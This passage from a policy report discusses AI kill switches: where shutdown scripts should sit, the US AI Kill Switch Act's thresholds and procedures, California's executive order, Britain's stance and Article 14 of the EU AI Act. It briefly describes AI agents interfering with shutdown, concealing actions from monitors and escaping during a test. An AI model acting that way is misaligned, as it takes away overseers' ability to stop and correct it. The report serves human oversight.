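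The broadest objection is that the theory covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A language model that has never been interrupted can still have learned about shutdown from ordinary text, and it can find the shutdown script among its files. Neither model justifies leaving the switch within the agent's reach, so the script that stops the agent at five o'clock should be on a computer the agent can't access.

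### The US kill-switch bills

Companies own most of the switches described so far and may not want to use them. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned", because shutting down a system costs money and helps competitors. This is probably the best argument for letting a government order a shutdown.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a bill from Representative Kean.

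Lieu and Moran's bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

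DHS could order any of these measures once it determined that a covered incident had occurred, but the order would have to be proportionate. An incident is covered if the AI interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. DHS could therefore issue an order before anyone was hurt, but not solely because it predicted danger. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify this. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

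The procedure is far too slow to be the first line of defence. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and an agent issuing 5 commands a second could issue 6.48 million in that time. The bill also doesn't set a maximum time for stopping a system. It would be more useful for making companies build a switch, and for forcing a company to use its switch if it had refused.

A mistaken order could also stay in force for days while a company, which would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, waits up to five days for an answer. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that depend on a model would be unable to operate. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to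 a backup or an earlier version.

The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents got out, but the bill would still apply only to systems that a company offers to others. This gap is strange because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released.

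The revenue threshold narrows the bill further. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach it, which should reassure businesses that merely use AI. The threshold also excludes a small company with a dangerous model. The bill might also not cover a developer that publishes its model's weights for others to download, although DHS could take such releases into account when it updated the definitions.

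Some critics object to the idea of a switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the phrase is reductive for such a complex web of technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to think of many actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". The bill's text is closer to Kahana's view than its title suggests, because it lists graduated measures.

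In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their next caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### California, Britain and the European Union

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face had all criticized it. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements". A company can plainly stop a model on its own servers, but it may well be infeasible to guarantee that nobody will ever run a copy of a published model.

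Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order on 18 September 2026. The order didn't require a switch but told state agencies to recommend changes in the law by 16 November, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The governor's summary, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), includes a requirement, missing from the House bill, that an independent organization continually verify that the switch works. Safety engineers would recognize this as proof testing. Under the House bill, DHS would check compliance only after ordering a shutdown, which is too late to find a defect before the switch is needed.

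The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require developers of large systems to show that they can shut those systems down. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to act. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority.

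In Britain, by contrast, the government had rejected calls for a kill switch by mid-September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel had backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly. Hale's title comes from a remark that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. That argument shows only that the power would be limited. A British switch couldn't shut down an American data centre, but it could stop a system running in Britain, and a network block could cut British users off from a foreign one.

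Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires a stop control for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. It gives the control to the people overseeing the system, not to the government. Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can disregard or reverse their output and can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. However, this awareness does little to relieve approval fatigue in a reviewer who still has 200 requests to read.

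The phrase "in a safe state" makes Article 14 of the EU AI Act more demanding than a rule that only requires an off switch, because the provider has to work out what happens after the stop. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. An agent that clears old files probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it could delete a customer database.

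Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone that to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the agreed date is 2 August 2028.
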